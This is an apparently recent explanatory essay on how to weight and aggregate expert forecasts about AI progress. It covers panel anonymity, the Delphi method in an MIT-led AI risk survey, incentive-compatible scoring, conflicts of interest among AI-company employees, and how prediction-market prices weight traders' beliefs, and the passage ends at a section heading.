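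### Anonymous to whom?

Experts can be anonymous to the public, to one another or to the organiser. The Clark Center publishes each economist's answer under the economist's name. Metaculus lets people forecast under usernames, so readers may not know who a forecaster is, but the site can still score each user's forecasts.

| Who can't link an answer to a name | Weights the organiser can still use | Main cost |
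|---|---|---|
| The public | Track record, exposure, quality of analysis | Readers have to trust the organiser's scores |
| Other panelists | The same, but not panelists' opinions of one another | Panelists can't tell who has direct knowledge |
| The organiser, if each expert keeps one pseudonym | Track record, quality of analysis | Nobody can verify an expert's job or stop one person from joining twice |
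| The organiser, if nothing links an expert's answers | Quality of analysis, stated confidence | No expert can build a track record |

Anonymous experts can still build track records if each keeps the same label. The survey of US economic forecasters that Elliott and Liao analysed publishes individual forecasts under identification numbers, which lets researchers follow one person over many quarters. If experts can drop a pseudonym after a bad year and start again under a new one, the surviving records will overstate how accurate those experts are.

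Exposure scores are harder to keep anonymous. If a panel publishes its members' names, only one of them works at a company that trains frontier models, and the organiser publishes each answer with an exposure score beside it, readers can identify that member's answer by its score, which will be the highest. Publishing only combined results may not protect anonymity either. Suppose the organiser gives the expert who said 80% in the five-expert example twice the weight of each of the others, explains this rule, and publishes both the equally weighted mean (33%) and the weighted mean (40.8%). A reader can multiply 40.8 by six, subtract five times 33, and recover the 80% forecast almost exactly. Publishing both results is good practice on a large panel but can break a promise of privacy on a small one.

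### The Delphi method and the MIT-led study

In the Delphi method, an organiser collects answers and reasons privately, shows everyone a summary without names, and asks the same people to answer again. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described an early use in 1963. Hiding names from the other panelists makes junior people less likely to defer to senior ones, and lets people change their minds without embarrassment. The organiser still has to know who gave which answers, at least by pseudonym, to show people their own earlier answers.

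Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the method to ask 272 experts about 24 risks, including cyberattacks, loss of privacy and job losses. According to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included national policymakers and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, who may find it hard to speak freely under their own names.

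In the first round, in September 2025, panelists gave ratings and could add reasons. In October the researchers showed them histograms of the ratings, other panelists' comments without names, and summaries of the comments, and invited them to revise their answers. They did the same in November with the October results. The later surveys came with each person's earlier answers filled in. A total of 214 people completed all three rounds.

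To measure each risk's severity, Saeri and colleagues had experts divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and averaged these distributions. They reported medians for other ratings, such as how responsible governments are for addressing a risk. They describe no weighting of respondents, but experts rated severity only for the risks on which they said they had expertise, about eight of the 24 on average. In effect, experts chose their own weight for each risk, either zero or an equal share. The number who claimed expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

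This arrangement can create a conflict of interest unrelated to AI companies, because people who study a risk may get more funding and attention if it looks serious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own subjects. However, overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, and only 20th for severity in the specialists' ratings. This is weak evidence because the two questions differ, but it suggests that specialists don't always make their own subject look worst.

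Anonymity also doesn't stop people from drifting towards the group's answer. Suppose the five experts who said 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80% see the mean, 33%, and each moves halfway towards it. The mean is still 33%, but the standard deviation falls from 28 percentage points to 14, and the median rises from 20% to 26.5%. The panel looks more united, although nobody has learned anything new about the event. Experts may also have better reasons to move, such as a persuasive comment. An organiser could try to separate the two effects by showing half of the panel only the comments and the other half both the comments and the numbers.

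Saeri and colleagues have made the study's data public, but they removed identifiers from the comments they quote, so readers of these comments can't tell whether the person who wrote a persuasive warning gave a catastrophe a 2% or a 60% chance. It is also unclear which test of agreement the researchers applied to ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. The main text and the supplement both require at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median, but the main text also requires more than 60% to match the median exactly, while the supplement requires more than 50%.

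Saeri and colleagues' paper has 188 authors, many of whom were panelists. It lists their affiliations, so readers can identify much of the panel but not how each person answered. Saeri and colleagues accept that some panelists may work for organisations with a commercial or political interest in AI. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of those interests. This argument is only partly convincing, because anonymity makes it safer for an employee to contradict her employer but also lets her repeat the employer's position without risking her reputation.

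One way to check for conflicts of interest is to compare the answers of panelists with and without a financial stake. Nine panelists said they worked for frontier AI companies, about 4% of those who named a type of employer. If they claimed expertise on environmental harm as often as everyone else, only one or two of them would have rated it, and publishing their average could reveal an individual's answer. An outside auditor could make the comparison privately and publish only whether the groups differed.

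### Competing for weight

Experts get the best Brier score on average by reporting what they believe, but they can sometimes improve their chance of ranking highly by exaggerating. Suppose 100 experts answer ten independent questions, and the organiser will keep the five with the best scores. Everyone correctly believes that each event has a 70% chance. If they all say so, they tie, and each has a 5% chance of selection. If one expert instead answers 100% every time, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30. But she beats all the others if nine or ten of the events happen, which raises her chance of selection to 15%.

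Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, analysed this incentive for forecasts of quantities. Each forecaster in their model has both public and private evidence. Suppose the public evidence suggests that a milestone will arrive in 2040, an expert's private evidence suggests 2030, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 2035. If only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, she should move her forecast further from 2040, because fewer rivals will be close to the right answer if it is far from the date the public evidence suggests. When many forecasters reason this way, each puts about 62% of the weight on private evidence instead of 50%, so she reports roughly 2034.

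Exaggeration makes each forecast a little worse, but it can improve their average. In the earlier example, where five experts' mean relied too heavily on a public estimate, the mean had an error variance of 0.30 when the experts forecast honestly. If they each put 62% of the weight on their private estimates, the mean's error variance falls to 0.22, even though that of each individual forecast rises from 0.50 to 0.53. Some competition may therefore help an organiser who combines everyone's forecasts, but it won't help one who wants to identify good forecasters, because it makes the ranking depend more on luck.

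Reputation can have the opposite effect. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's other model, forecasters want to appear well informed, and observers judge them by comparing their forecasts with the outcome. The expert whose private evidence suggests 2030 expects the milestone in 2035, so she wants observers to believe that her evidence pointed to 2035. If observers assume that forecasters are honest, she should report what an honest person with evidence pointing to 2035 would forecast, which is between 2037 and 2038. Observers who understand this incentive stop taking forecasts at face value, and forecasters can then communicate only rough information, such as whether they expect the milestone early or late. Withholding names from the public weakens the incentive to protect a reputation, but a ranking of pseudonyms can still encourage exaggeration if a high rank brings a prize or more weight.

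Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, designed contests that make honesty the best strategy. Instead of awarding the prize to the best score, the organiser holds a lottery. Let each of n experts have a score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. An expert's chance of winning is

(1/n) × (1 + her score − the average score of the others).

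In the five-expert example, if the event happens, the expert who said 80% has a 32% chance of winning the prize and the expert who said 5% has an 11% chance. In this formula, an expert's forecast affects only her own score. Her honest forecast gives her the highest expected score, so it also gives her the best chance of winning.

For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold a lottery on each question and award the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster almost always wins. But this version guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change an expert's opinion about the others, and AI questions often don't meet that condition.

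An organiser who wants weights instead of a winner can avoid this problem by averaging each expert's chances of winning over all the seed questions and using the averages as weights. These weights sum to one, and an expert who wants the highest expected weight should answer each question honestly even if the questions are related. No expert can get more than twice an equal share, which may be an advantage when there are only a few seed questions.

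Even so, experts who answer seed questions honestly may not answer the questions that matter honestly. An expert who has already earned her weight may care more about influencing the result than about a score she will receive in 2050. Suppose the person who said 50% in the five-expert example wants the published mean to be as close as possible to 50%. She should answer 100%, which raises the mean from 33% to 43%, and the more weight she has, the further she can move it. The median would stay at 20%. An expert whose honest forecast is above the median can't raise it by exaggerating, which is another reason to use a median when experts have a stake in the result.

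The severity results in the MIT-led study are means, so a single extreme answer can shift them. If 34 people rated environmental harm and one raised her probability of catastrophe from 10% to 100%, the average would rise by 2.6 percentage points. There is no sign that anyone did this, but a reader who suspects it can also check the median.

When weights depend on written analysis, experts can now ask a language model to rewrite their explanations to fit the graders' rubric. A short interview about a few randomly chosen answers would be harder to fake, but the interviewer would learn who each expert is.

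### Frontier Watch

Frontier Watch is a new project that tries to keep AI companies' financial interests out of an expert panel. Respondents judge how close AI is to superintelligence, and the project combines their answers into a number from 0 to 1 called the Singularity Index. Caruso (2026) set out the rules in *Frontier Watch* in July. Respondents answer separately, without discussion. The project publishes the median and spread but no individual scores, and only after at least ten qualified people have responded. Respondents can ask to be acknowledged by name, but the project never links names to scores.

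Reporting the median protects privacy more than the ten-person minimum does. Suppose ten people's scores had a mean of 0.50, and the mean rose to 0.52 when an eleventh person joined and the other scores stayed the same. Anyone could work out that the newcomer's score was 11 × 0.52 − 10 × 0.50 = 0.72, but this calculation doesn't work with medians.

Ten respondents are also too few for a precise result. Even if they were a random sample of all qualified experts, a confidence interval of about 98% for the median of all those experts would run from the second-lowest score to the second-highest, which is most of the spread. The respondents aren't a random sample, and Caruso calls expert selection "the live problem". He describes the pool as small and the early readings as preliminary. He also mentions a preliminary public reading without saying how many people it came from, although the first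 full set of responses was still incomplete.

The index weights the areas that respondents assess, not the respondents themselves. The five areas are reasoning, the pace of progress, autonomy, AI's ability to improve AI, and computing infrastructure. Caruso gives reasoning the most weight but doesn't publish the weights. Suppose reasoning counted for 40% and each of the other areas for 15%. Someone who gave reasoning 0.8 and everything else 0.4 would have an overall score of 0.56, compared with 0.48 under equal weights. Everyone's answers go through the same formula, so no respondent's overall score counts for more than another's. Two further areas, governance and international competition, appear beside the index but don't affect it.

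The method has changed since July, and Caruso's company now recruits volunteers for quarterly assessments (Q16 PBC, *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment of frontier AI capability*). Panelists coordinate on a shared online platform, and what they discuss there determines whether they remain anonymous to one another and answer as independently as the July rules require. In July the index was the share of the distance to superintelligence that AI had already covered. In the quarterly version it is a probability judgment about how close the threshold is, which the organisers derive from answers to concrete questions about the past three months. Comparing July's number with a later one could therefore be misleading.

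The first full quarterly cycle runs from 1 to 31 October 2026, after a practice round in September. As of 7 October, no results from it seem to have appeared.

Frontier Watch has a commercial interest. The basic reading is free, but customers pay for the underlying analysis. Caruso discloses this and argues that his incentive is to be accurate, whatever date that implies. His argument is less reassuring because nobody can check the accuracy. As he acknowledges, the threshold for superintelligence has no precise definition, so a wrong reading may never hurt the company. Paying customers may also be more interested in a number that moves than in one that stays the same for a year.

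### Should AI companies' employees have a vote?

Q16 PBC asks panelists not to be employed at any of the labs it assesses. This gives zero weight to some of the people most exposed to frontier AI, who would get the most weight on an exposure-weighted panel.

The first argument for excluding AI company employees is that they often own shares whose value depends on what investors believe about AI. Caruso points out that the investor Masayoshi Son predicted in 2024 that superintelligence was about ten years away, then in 2026 that it was about two, and said he had deliberately made the first estimate long. Caruso also cites OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which for a time included a definition of AGI based on profits. A biased forecaster can therefore err in either direction, so an organiser can't correct insiders' answers by subtracting a fixed amount.

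But these examples are public statements by people who run or finance companies, so they are weak evidence of what a researcher would say in an anonymous survey. Even an employee with shares gains almost nothing by shifting the survey's median. She may still make an honest mistake because she shares her colleagues' assumptions.

Insiders may also know things before outsiders do. The blogger thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many forecasters moved their timelines earlier after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported from inside Anthropic. He asks why they needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their pace of development. If he is right, those forecasters had discounted useful information because of who provided it. Nobody knows yet whether their new timelines are more accurate.

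The case for excluding forecasters with conflicts of interest depends partly on the size of the panel. If LEAP's 20 original members from leading AI companies all gave forecasts 20 percentage points too high, the mean of all 339 experts would rise by only 1.2 points. Three such people on a ten-person panel would raise the mean by 6 points, so exclusion makes more sense for a project as small as Frontier Watch. Weighting by exposure would increase the effect of this bias on a large panel. If it raised the 20 employees' share of the weight from 6% to 24%, as in the earlier example, the mean would rise by almost 5 points.

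Equal weighting also limits how much a small minority's private information can improve the mean, even if the minority is honest. If those 20 people were right and everyone else was 20 points too low, counting them equally would correct only 1.2 points of the error. Employees may be more useful if they give the panel evidence instead of forecasting. They could describe how they use unreleased systems, and the other experts could question them and then revise their own forecasts. Employees would still choose what to disclose, so the panel would also benefit from independent evaluators with access to the same systems.

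An exclusion rule based on current employment also misses former employees who still own shares, investors, staff of chip companies, and researchers whose funding depends on concern about AI. Excluding all of them could leave very few people who know the subject well. An organiser could instead ask every panelist to declare financial interests privately, publish how many people have each kind, and report results with and without each group. The groups would have to be large enough to protect individuals' anonymity, and the nine frontier-company employees in the MIT-led study would fall just short of Frontier Watch's minimum of ten.

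## Prediction markets as a weighting rule

A prediction market can admit AI companies' employees without anyone deciding how much to trust them. Traders who think they know something can bet more, and traders who keep losing have less to bet with. A trader's money therefore works as a weight on their forecast, and under some simple assumptions that weight can be calculated.

### How money becomes weight

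Consider a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Its price is π, and a trader with wealth w believes that the event has probability p. If she buys x contracts, she will have w + x(1 − π) if the event happens and w − xπ if it doesn't. (A negative x means that she sells contracts, which is a bet against the event.)

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assume that every trader follows the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Over many bets, someone who follows it almost certainly ends up richer than an otherwise identical person who doesn't. The trader therefore chooses x to maximise

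p ln(w + x(1 − π)) + (1 − p) ln(w − xπ).

Setting the derivative to zero and solving for x gives

x = w(p − π) / (π(1 − π)).

A trader buys if she thinks the event is more likely than the price implies, and sells if she thinks it is less likely. The size of her bet is proportional to her wealth and to her disagreement with the price.

Whenever one trader buys a contract, another has to sell it, so the values of x for all traders must add up to zero. Since π(1 − π) is the same for everyone, this means that the sum of wᵢ(pᵢ − π) is zero, and therefore

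π = Σwᵢpᵢ / Σwᵢ.

The price is the mean of the traders' beliefs, weighted by each trader's share of the total wealth. If all traders have the same wealth, the price is the plain mean.

The outcome then changes the weights. Substituting x into the expressions for the trader's wealth gives wp/π if the event happens and w(1 − p)/(1 − π) if it doesn't.

Suppose two traders have $50 each, and one believes 20% while the other believes 60%. The price is 40 cents, and the second trader buys about 42 contracts from the first. If the event happens, the first trader is left with 50 × 0.2/0.4 = $25 and the second has 50 × 0.6/0.4 = $75. If they hold the same two beliefs about the next question, its price will be 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%. If the first event doesn't happen, they have about $67 and $33, and the next price is 33%. (The formula assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price,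 which is more realistic in a large market than in a market of two.)

Bayes' rule would give the same weights. An observer might start out thinking that one of the two traders has the right probability, and that each is equally likely to be the one. After the event happens, the observer should give the second trader a probability of (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.4 = 75% of being right, which is also that trader's new share of the money.

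Weights can change quickly. If the five experts who said 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 80% trade with $20 each, the price is 33%, the same as their mean. If the event happens, the expert who said 80% has 48% of the money, and the effective number of experts falls from 5 to 2.9 after a single question. If each expert repeated their forecast on the next question, the price would be 57%, or 21% if the first event hadn't happened.

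Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that such large shifts can do only limited harm in the long run, even though one outcome is weak evidence of skill. They measure accuracy by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Each question multiplies a trader's share of the money by the ratio of the probability she gave the outcome to the probability the market gave it. Because her share can never exceed one, the market's total log loss can exceed hers by at most ln(1/w), where w is her starting share. This bound holds for every trader, including the best.

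For 339 traders who start with equal amounts, the limit on how far the market's total log loss can exceed the best trader's is ln 339, or 5.8. Over ten questions, that is 0.58 per question, so the guarantee is hardly better than answering 50% to everything, which has a log loss of 0.69 per question. Over a thousand questions, the limit is 0.006 per question. A market may do much better than its worst case, but it needs resolved questions to find good forecasters, just as an organiser with seed questions does.

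Many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to staking the full amount on a belief between the bettor's own and the market's. A trader's weight then depends on her wealth and the fraction she stakes. If the trader who believes 60% in the first example stakes only half the Kelly amount, the price falls from 40% to 33%. Weighting by the fraction staked resembles the Clark Center's weighting by confidence, except that a trader who is confident and wrong loses money.

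The researchers also simulated 100 traders who bet repeatedly on the same kind of event, which had a true probability of 50%. When everyone staked the full Kelly amount, the price closely followed the share of past rounds in which the event had happened, even though no trader's beliefs changed. When everyone staked a fifth of that amount, the price was more volatile, as if each outcome counted 4% less with every round that passed, so an outcome from 17 rounds ago counted about half as much as the latest one. Giving recent outcomes more weight could help in a subject such as AI, where expertise goes out of date.

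In a real market, the wealth that gives traders their weight depends on more than how well they forecast the subject at hand. A rich novice can start with a large weight, and a skilled trader loses weight when she withdraws her winnings. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a large American prediction market. His capacity to move prices grew about 55,000-fold, and he can use it on any subject. According to *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sports accounted for 81% of monthly trading on Kalshi and 37% on its rival Polymarket. Money won on football can therefore help set the price of a contract about AI. No market rule prevents this, whereas an organiser who weighted an AI panel using seed questions about football would have to justify the choice.

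### Does the price equal the mean belief?

The result depends on how traders feel about risk. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who care only about expected profit and so bet their whole budget whenever the price differs at all from their belief.

Suppose the five experts trade this way with $20 each. At a price of 40 cents, the two who said 50% and 80% spend their $40 on 100 contracts that pay if the event happens. The other three spend their $60 on 100 contracts that pay if it doesn't, at 60 cents each. The number of contracts on each side is equal, so the price is 40%, although the experts' mean forecast is 33% and their median is 20%. The price would still be 40% if the most confident expert said 99%, or if the three sceptics all said 0%.

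Manski finds that, in general, the price equals the share of the money held by people whose beliefs are above the price. Someone who sees only a price of π can tell only that the mean belief lies between π² and 2π − π². For a price of 40%, the mean could be from 16% to 64%. For a price of 5%, the range is 0.25% to 9.75%, which is narrower in percentage points but not very helpful if the event is a catastrophe. Learning from the price doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because traders who move their beliefs towards the price without crossing it make the same bets as before.

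*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) is a reply to Manski, whose example Wolfers and Zitzewitz consider an extreme case. They show that the price equals the mean belief if traders maximise expected log wealth and richer traders don't hold systematically different beliefs. Gjerstad independently reached a similar conclusion in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also calculated prices for traders with other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the mean. The gap between them was largest for prices near 0% and 100%. The price was closer to 50% than the mean belief was when traders took more risk than log-wealth maximisers would, and further from 50% when they took less.

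Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tested the theory on the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry, according to polls. They worked out which distributions of beliefs could produce both figures, and the mean belief was always close to 55%. This is an easy test because prices near 50% usually match the mean belief closely in their model. The test also assumes that traders had the same beliefs as the people who answered the polls.

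AI questions are a harder case because opinions about them can be as far apart as the LEAP experts' forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems. Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge that their result, that prices are close to traders' average belief, may fail when beliefs are very dispersed, especially if they form two camps. Manski accepts the result for traders with log utility, but concludes that a price generally depends on traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk. Even a heavily traded market's price on a contentious AI question may therefore differ noticeably from what its traders believe on average.

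### Markets against polls

A market price could differ from the mean belief and still be the better forecast. The strongest evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team that selected the superforecasters during the US intelligence tournament. In an early comparison with more than 2,000 forecasters, Ungar, Mellors and colleagues found that both markets and teams beat averages of individual forecasts (*The Good Judgment Project*).

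Pavel Atanasov and others ran a larger experiment over two seasons of the tournament and published it as *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market, answer polls alone, or answer polls in teams, and asked them to forecast 261 events. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the teams had up to 15 members and the experiment excluded superforecasters. Traders competed on earnings, and poll participants competed on Brier scores.

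The market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the polled forecasts in both seasons. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting, because team members could discuss the questions while traders worked alone.

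Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed this difference by collecting both kinds of forecast from the same people. They assigned 535 volunteers to a play-money market on 113 yes-or-no questions about geopolitics. Traders had to state their own probability for an event before placing an order, so the researchers could compare the market's prices with several averages of the stated probabilities. Their Brier scores add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

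| Forecast | Average Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Equally weighted mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| The same, using only the latest 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| With weights for past accuracy as well | 0.217 |
| With extremizing as well | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the fully adjusted beliefs | 0.210 |

Dropping old forecasts improved the mean about as much as weighting by accuracy did, and extremizing added little. Part of the market's advantage over a simple mean therefore came from its price always being recent. A market would lose that part of its advantage against an expert panel that answers every question in the same week.

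The difference between the adjusted beliefs and the price could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The average of the two scored the same as the beliefs alone but beat the price much more consistently, on 85% of the questions (p = 0.004). Traders evidently had information that their trades had not fully brought into the price. An organiser with both a panel and a market may therefore do better by averaging them than by choosing one.

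The beliefs were more accurate than the price in the first half of each question's life, scoring 0.232 against 0.271, but the price was slightly ahead in the second half, at 0.185 against 0.191. Dana and colleagues fitted a line to these differences, which implies that in a busy market the price becomes the better forecast about three months before the question resolves. The questions stayed open for an average of only 102 days, so the line can't be extended to questions about 2040, but the trend is discouraging for long-range markets.

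In the same data, the ten most active traders accounted for 44% of the shares ordered, and the top 50 accounted for 70%. If each trader's weight were their share of the orders, the effective number of traders would be at most 47 out of 535. This concentration can help if the most active traders are also the most accurate. Among traders who were active on at least 25 questions, earnings correlated at 0.55 with the accuracy of stated beliefs. If both were normally distributed, the more accurate of two randomly chosen traders would earn more about 69% of the time.

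Selecting better forecasters made more difference than choosing between a market and a poll. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared four groups on 136 questions in the tournament's fourth season. Two were groups of elite forecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of an earlier season, with 122 in a market and 139 in team polls. The other two groups, one in each system, had more than 400 ordinary forecasters each. The poll forecasts in the table are weighted and extremized, and lower scores are again better.

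| | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team polls | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Elite groups improved the score by about 0.045 on average. Polls improved it by 0.015, which was not statistically significant. An equally weighted average of the elite poll forecasts scored 15% better than the weighted forecast of the ordinary poll group, which works out to a score of about 0.17, the same as the elite market's.

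The organisers didn't assign elite forecasters to markets or polls at random. Most who had been elite the year before chose to stay in polls, and most newcomers stayed in the system where they had qualified, so the comparison between elite markets and elite polls is less reliable than the one between ordinary groups.

In the polls' ordinary group, the most accurate forecaster got about 16 times as much weight as the median one. The organisers could base this ratio on 346 resolved questions from three earlier seasons. An organiser starting an AI panel has no such record, and using the same ratio with ten seed questions would mostly reward luck.

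A market can also help build a forecaster's track record. Atanasov and colleagues found that forecasters who had qualified as elite through trading profits later did about as well in polls as those who had qualified through Brier scores, although only 21 of the 126 people compared had qualified through profits. A panel organiser might therefore use trading profits as evidence of skill, but they are a noisier measure than Brier scores because a single large bet can account for much of a year's earnings.

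All these markets used play money. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's “Most Accurate” Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket, a real-money market, on central banks' interest-rate decisions. It reports average Brier scores of 0.135 for the superforecasters and 0.159 for Polymarket, with the superforecasters ahead on 76% of the 1,756 daily forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial stake in this comparison too, and many of the forecasts share an outcome because they concern the same meeting. The result still counts against the idea that real money is enough to make a market the best forecaster.

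### What limits markets on AI

None of these trials tested forecasts about AI, and AI questions have several features that make markets work badly.

The first is a shortage of traders. When a question attracts few people, someone who wants to bet may find no one to take the other side, and the last price may be weeks old. One remedy is an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price as people buy. Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to markets with or without a market maker. Across 147 questions, the markets that had one were more accurate, especially when there was little trading.

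In those markets, contracts paid $100 in play money and each trader started with $10,000. Buying 100 contracts on a new question cost about $5,500 and raised the price from $50 to about $60. A trader who spent all $10,000 on that question could raise the price only to about $66. The market maker could lose up to about $17,300 per question, and in a real-money market someone would have to cover that loss. A foundation that wanted forecasts on an obscure AI question could cover it, much as it might pay experts to join a panel.

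Long-range questions tie up traders' money. Suppose everyone thinks an event has a 5% chance of happening within ten years, and savings accounts pay 4% a year. A contract that pays $1 in ten years if the event doesn't happen is worth 0.95 / 1.04¹⁰ = 64 cents today. Nobody will pay more than that, so nobody will bet against the event unless the contract that pays $1 if it does happen costs more than 36 cents. If a few enthusiasts push that contract's price to 35 cents, no one else has a reason to push it back down. With three months to go, the 36-cent threshold falls to 6 cents, so the problem almost disappears. Traders can sell early only if they find a buyer. A platform could remove most of the distortion by paying interest on money tied up in contracts.

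Contracts also need a definition that someone can apply. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, narrow targets are easier to reach than the broad ones in expert surveys, which is probably part of the reason markets give earlier dates for AGI. Even with a broad definition, traders bet on what the judge will decide. Suppose a trader sees a 30% chance that a system will meet the definition by the deadline, and a 20% chance that the judge will accept a weaker system if none does. A contract that pays $1 is then worth 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = $0.44 to her, which overstates her estimate of the chance of AGI by 14 percentage points. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticizes this kind of gaming of resolution criteria, and adds that markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest.

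The same post notes that markets seldom offer conditional contracts, such as one on whether AI progress will slow if a government restricts the largest training runs. The platform has to refund everyone if the condition isn't met, and few customers want to bet on these contracts. The organizers of an expert panel can ask conditional questions without facing either problem.

Insiders are both a strength and a weakness of prediction markets. An engineer who knows that a model will be released next week can bet on it, and the price moves without anyone scoring her exposure to frontier AI. She gets extra weight on the questions where she knows something and can stay out of the rest, so the weighting is more precise than any exposure score based on a job title. *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but can only make prices more accurate. That seems too strong for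 a small market. If outsiders expect to lose to employees of AI companies, they may stop trading, and the employees will have nobody to bet against. An insider who can delay a release also has some control over the outcome she is betting on.

Employees' bets may not reveal their beliefs, either. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that an event affects traders' wealth only through the contract, but an AI company's employee may own shares that would rise sharply if AGI arrived. Suppose she maximises expected log wealth, AGI would double her wealth, and she thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline. She gains from selling contracts that pay $1 if AGI arrives by then at any price above 33 cents, because the sale makes her money if AGI doesn't arrive, when she would be poorer. An observer who reads this insurance as a forecast will conclude that she is sceptical about AGI.

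Other people may want to move the price, perhaps to help a company raise money. Suppose honest traders have $100,000 between them and all put the probability at 20%. By the formula above, someone with $20,000 who bets as if he believed the probability was 90% raises the price to 32%. If the honest traders had $10 million, he would barely move it. Dana and colleagues cite research in which such attempts usually failed because they gave other traders a chance to profit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that long-range markets with few traders are especially vulnerable. Both claims can be true because traders have little incentive to correct a price if they must wait ten years for the profit.

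Contracts on human extinction fail for a more basic reason, which is that a buyer who wins can't collect. The first term in the formula for expected log wealth covers the case where the event happens. If the trader is dead in that case, her bet doesn't affect the term, and she does best by selling contracts at any price above zero. Since everyone wants to sell, the price goes to zero even if every trader thinks extinction has a 30% chance. A price of one cent would therefore be almost no evidence of what people believe.

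Paying the pessimist in advance avoids part of the problem. Suppose someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 20% receives $100 now and promises to repay a larger amount if humanity survives. If both sides could otherwise earn 4% a year, she expects to gain as long as the repayment is below $185. A lender who puts the chance at 5% needs at least $156, so they can agree on an amount between the two. But the lender must trust her to repay after ten years, and a small doubt about repayment would change the terms as much as a real disagreement about extinction. Ordinary contracts could in principle cover a catastrophe that most people survive, provided that the platform and its money survived too.

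### Comparing a market with an AI panel

To find out whether a market or an equally weighted panel forecasts AI better, researchers would need forecasts from both on the same questions, made at the same time. The sources they might compare also combine individual forecasts in different ways.

| Source | What people do | Who gets more weight |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | State probabilities | Nobody, since it reports medians for each group |
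| Metaculus Community Prediction | State probabilities | People who forecast recently |
| Kalshi and Polymarket | Bet real money | People who bet more |
| Manifold | Bet play money | People who bet more |

Metaculus often appears in lists of prediction markets, but it is a poll. A gap between LEAP and Metaculus reflects who answered and how the site combined their answers, and it provides no evidence about betting. (The Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to good forecasters, was also a poll.)

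Similarly worded forecasts can differ greatly. The median LEAP expert's central date for AGI is 2050, but this is conditional on the panel recognising AGI before 2100, which had a median probability of 80%. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. A market contract on AGI by 2050 priced at 50 cents would imply a probability about ten points higher than the panel's, even though both would appear to give 2050 as the central date.

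A fair comparison between a market and an expert panel would also use prices from the days when the panel was answering. In Wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI research, company valuations, hiring and data centre construction, all of which a market could cover with contracts at fixed thresholds. The wave closed shortly before GPT-5.2's result on LiveCodeBench Pro. A market price from the following week would have reflected this news, so any better score would have shown only that traders answered later.

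Comparing polls and markets on AI would also require many questions. In the fourth-season comparison, polls beat markets by 0.015 on 136 questions, about one and a half times the standard error. For a difference of that size to reach two standard errors, researchers would need about 240 independent questions. AI questions are not independent, so the real requirement is higher. Ten or twenty matched questions could reveal only a very large gap in accuracy.

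## Forecasts of AI progress that have been checked against outcomes

Researchers have checked several groups' forecasts of AI progress against outcomes. Only Metaculus appears to have scored a forecast that gave some people more weight than others, and its weighted formula beat its ordinary crowd forecast on 46 AI questions. Some of the other organisers published separate results for different groups of forecasters, which is enough to estimate what difference weighting would have made.

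### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

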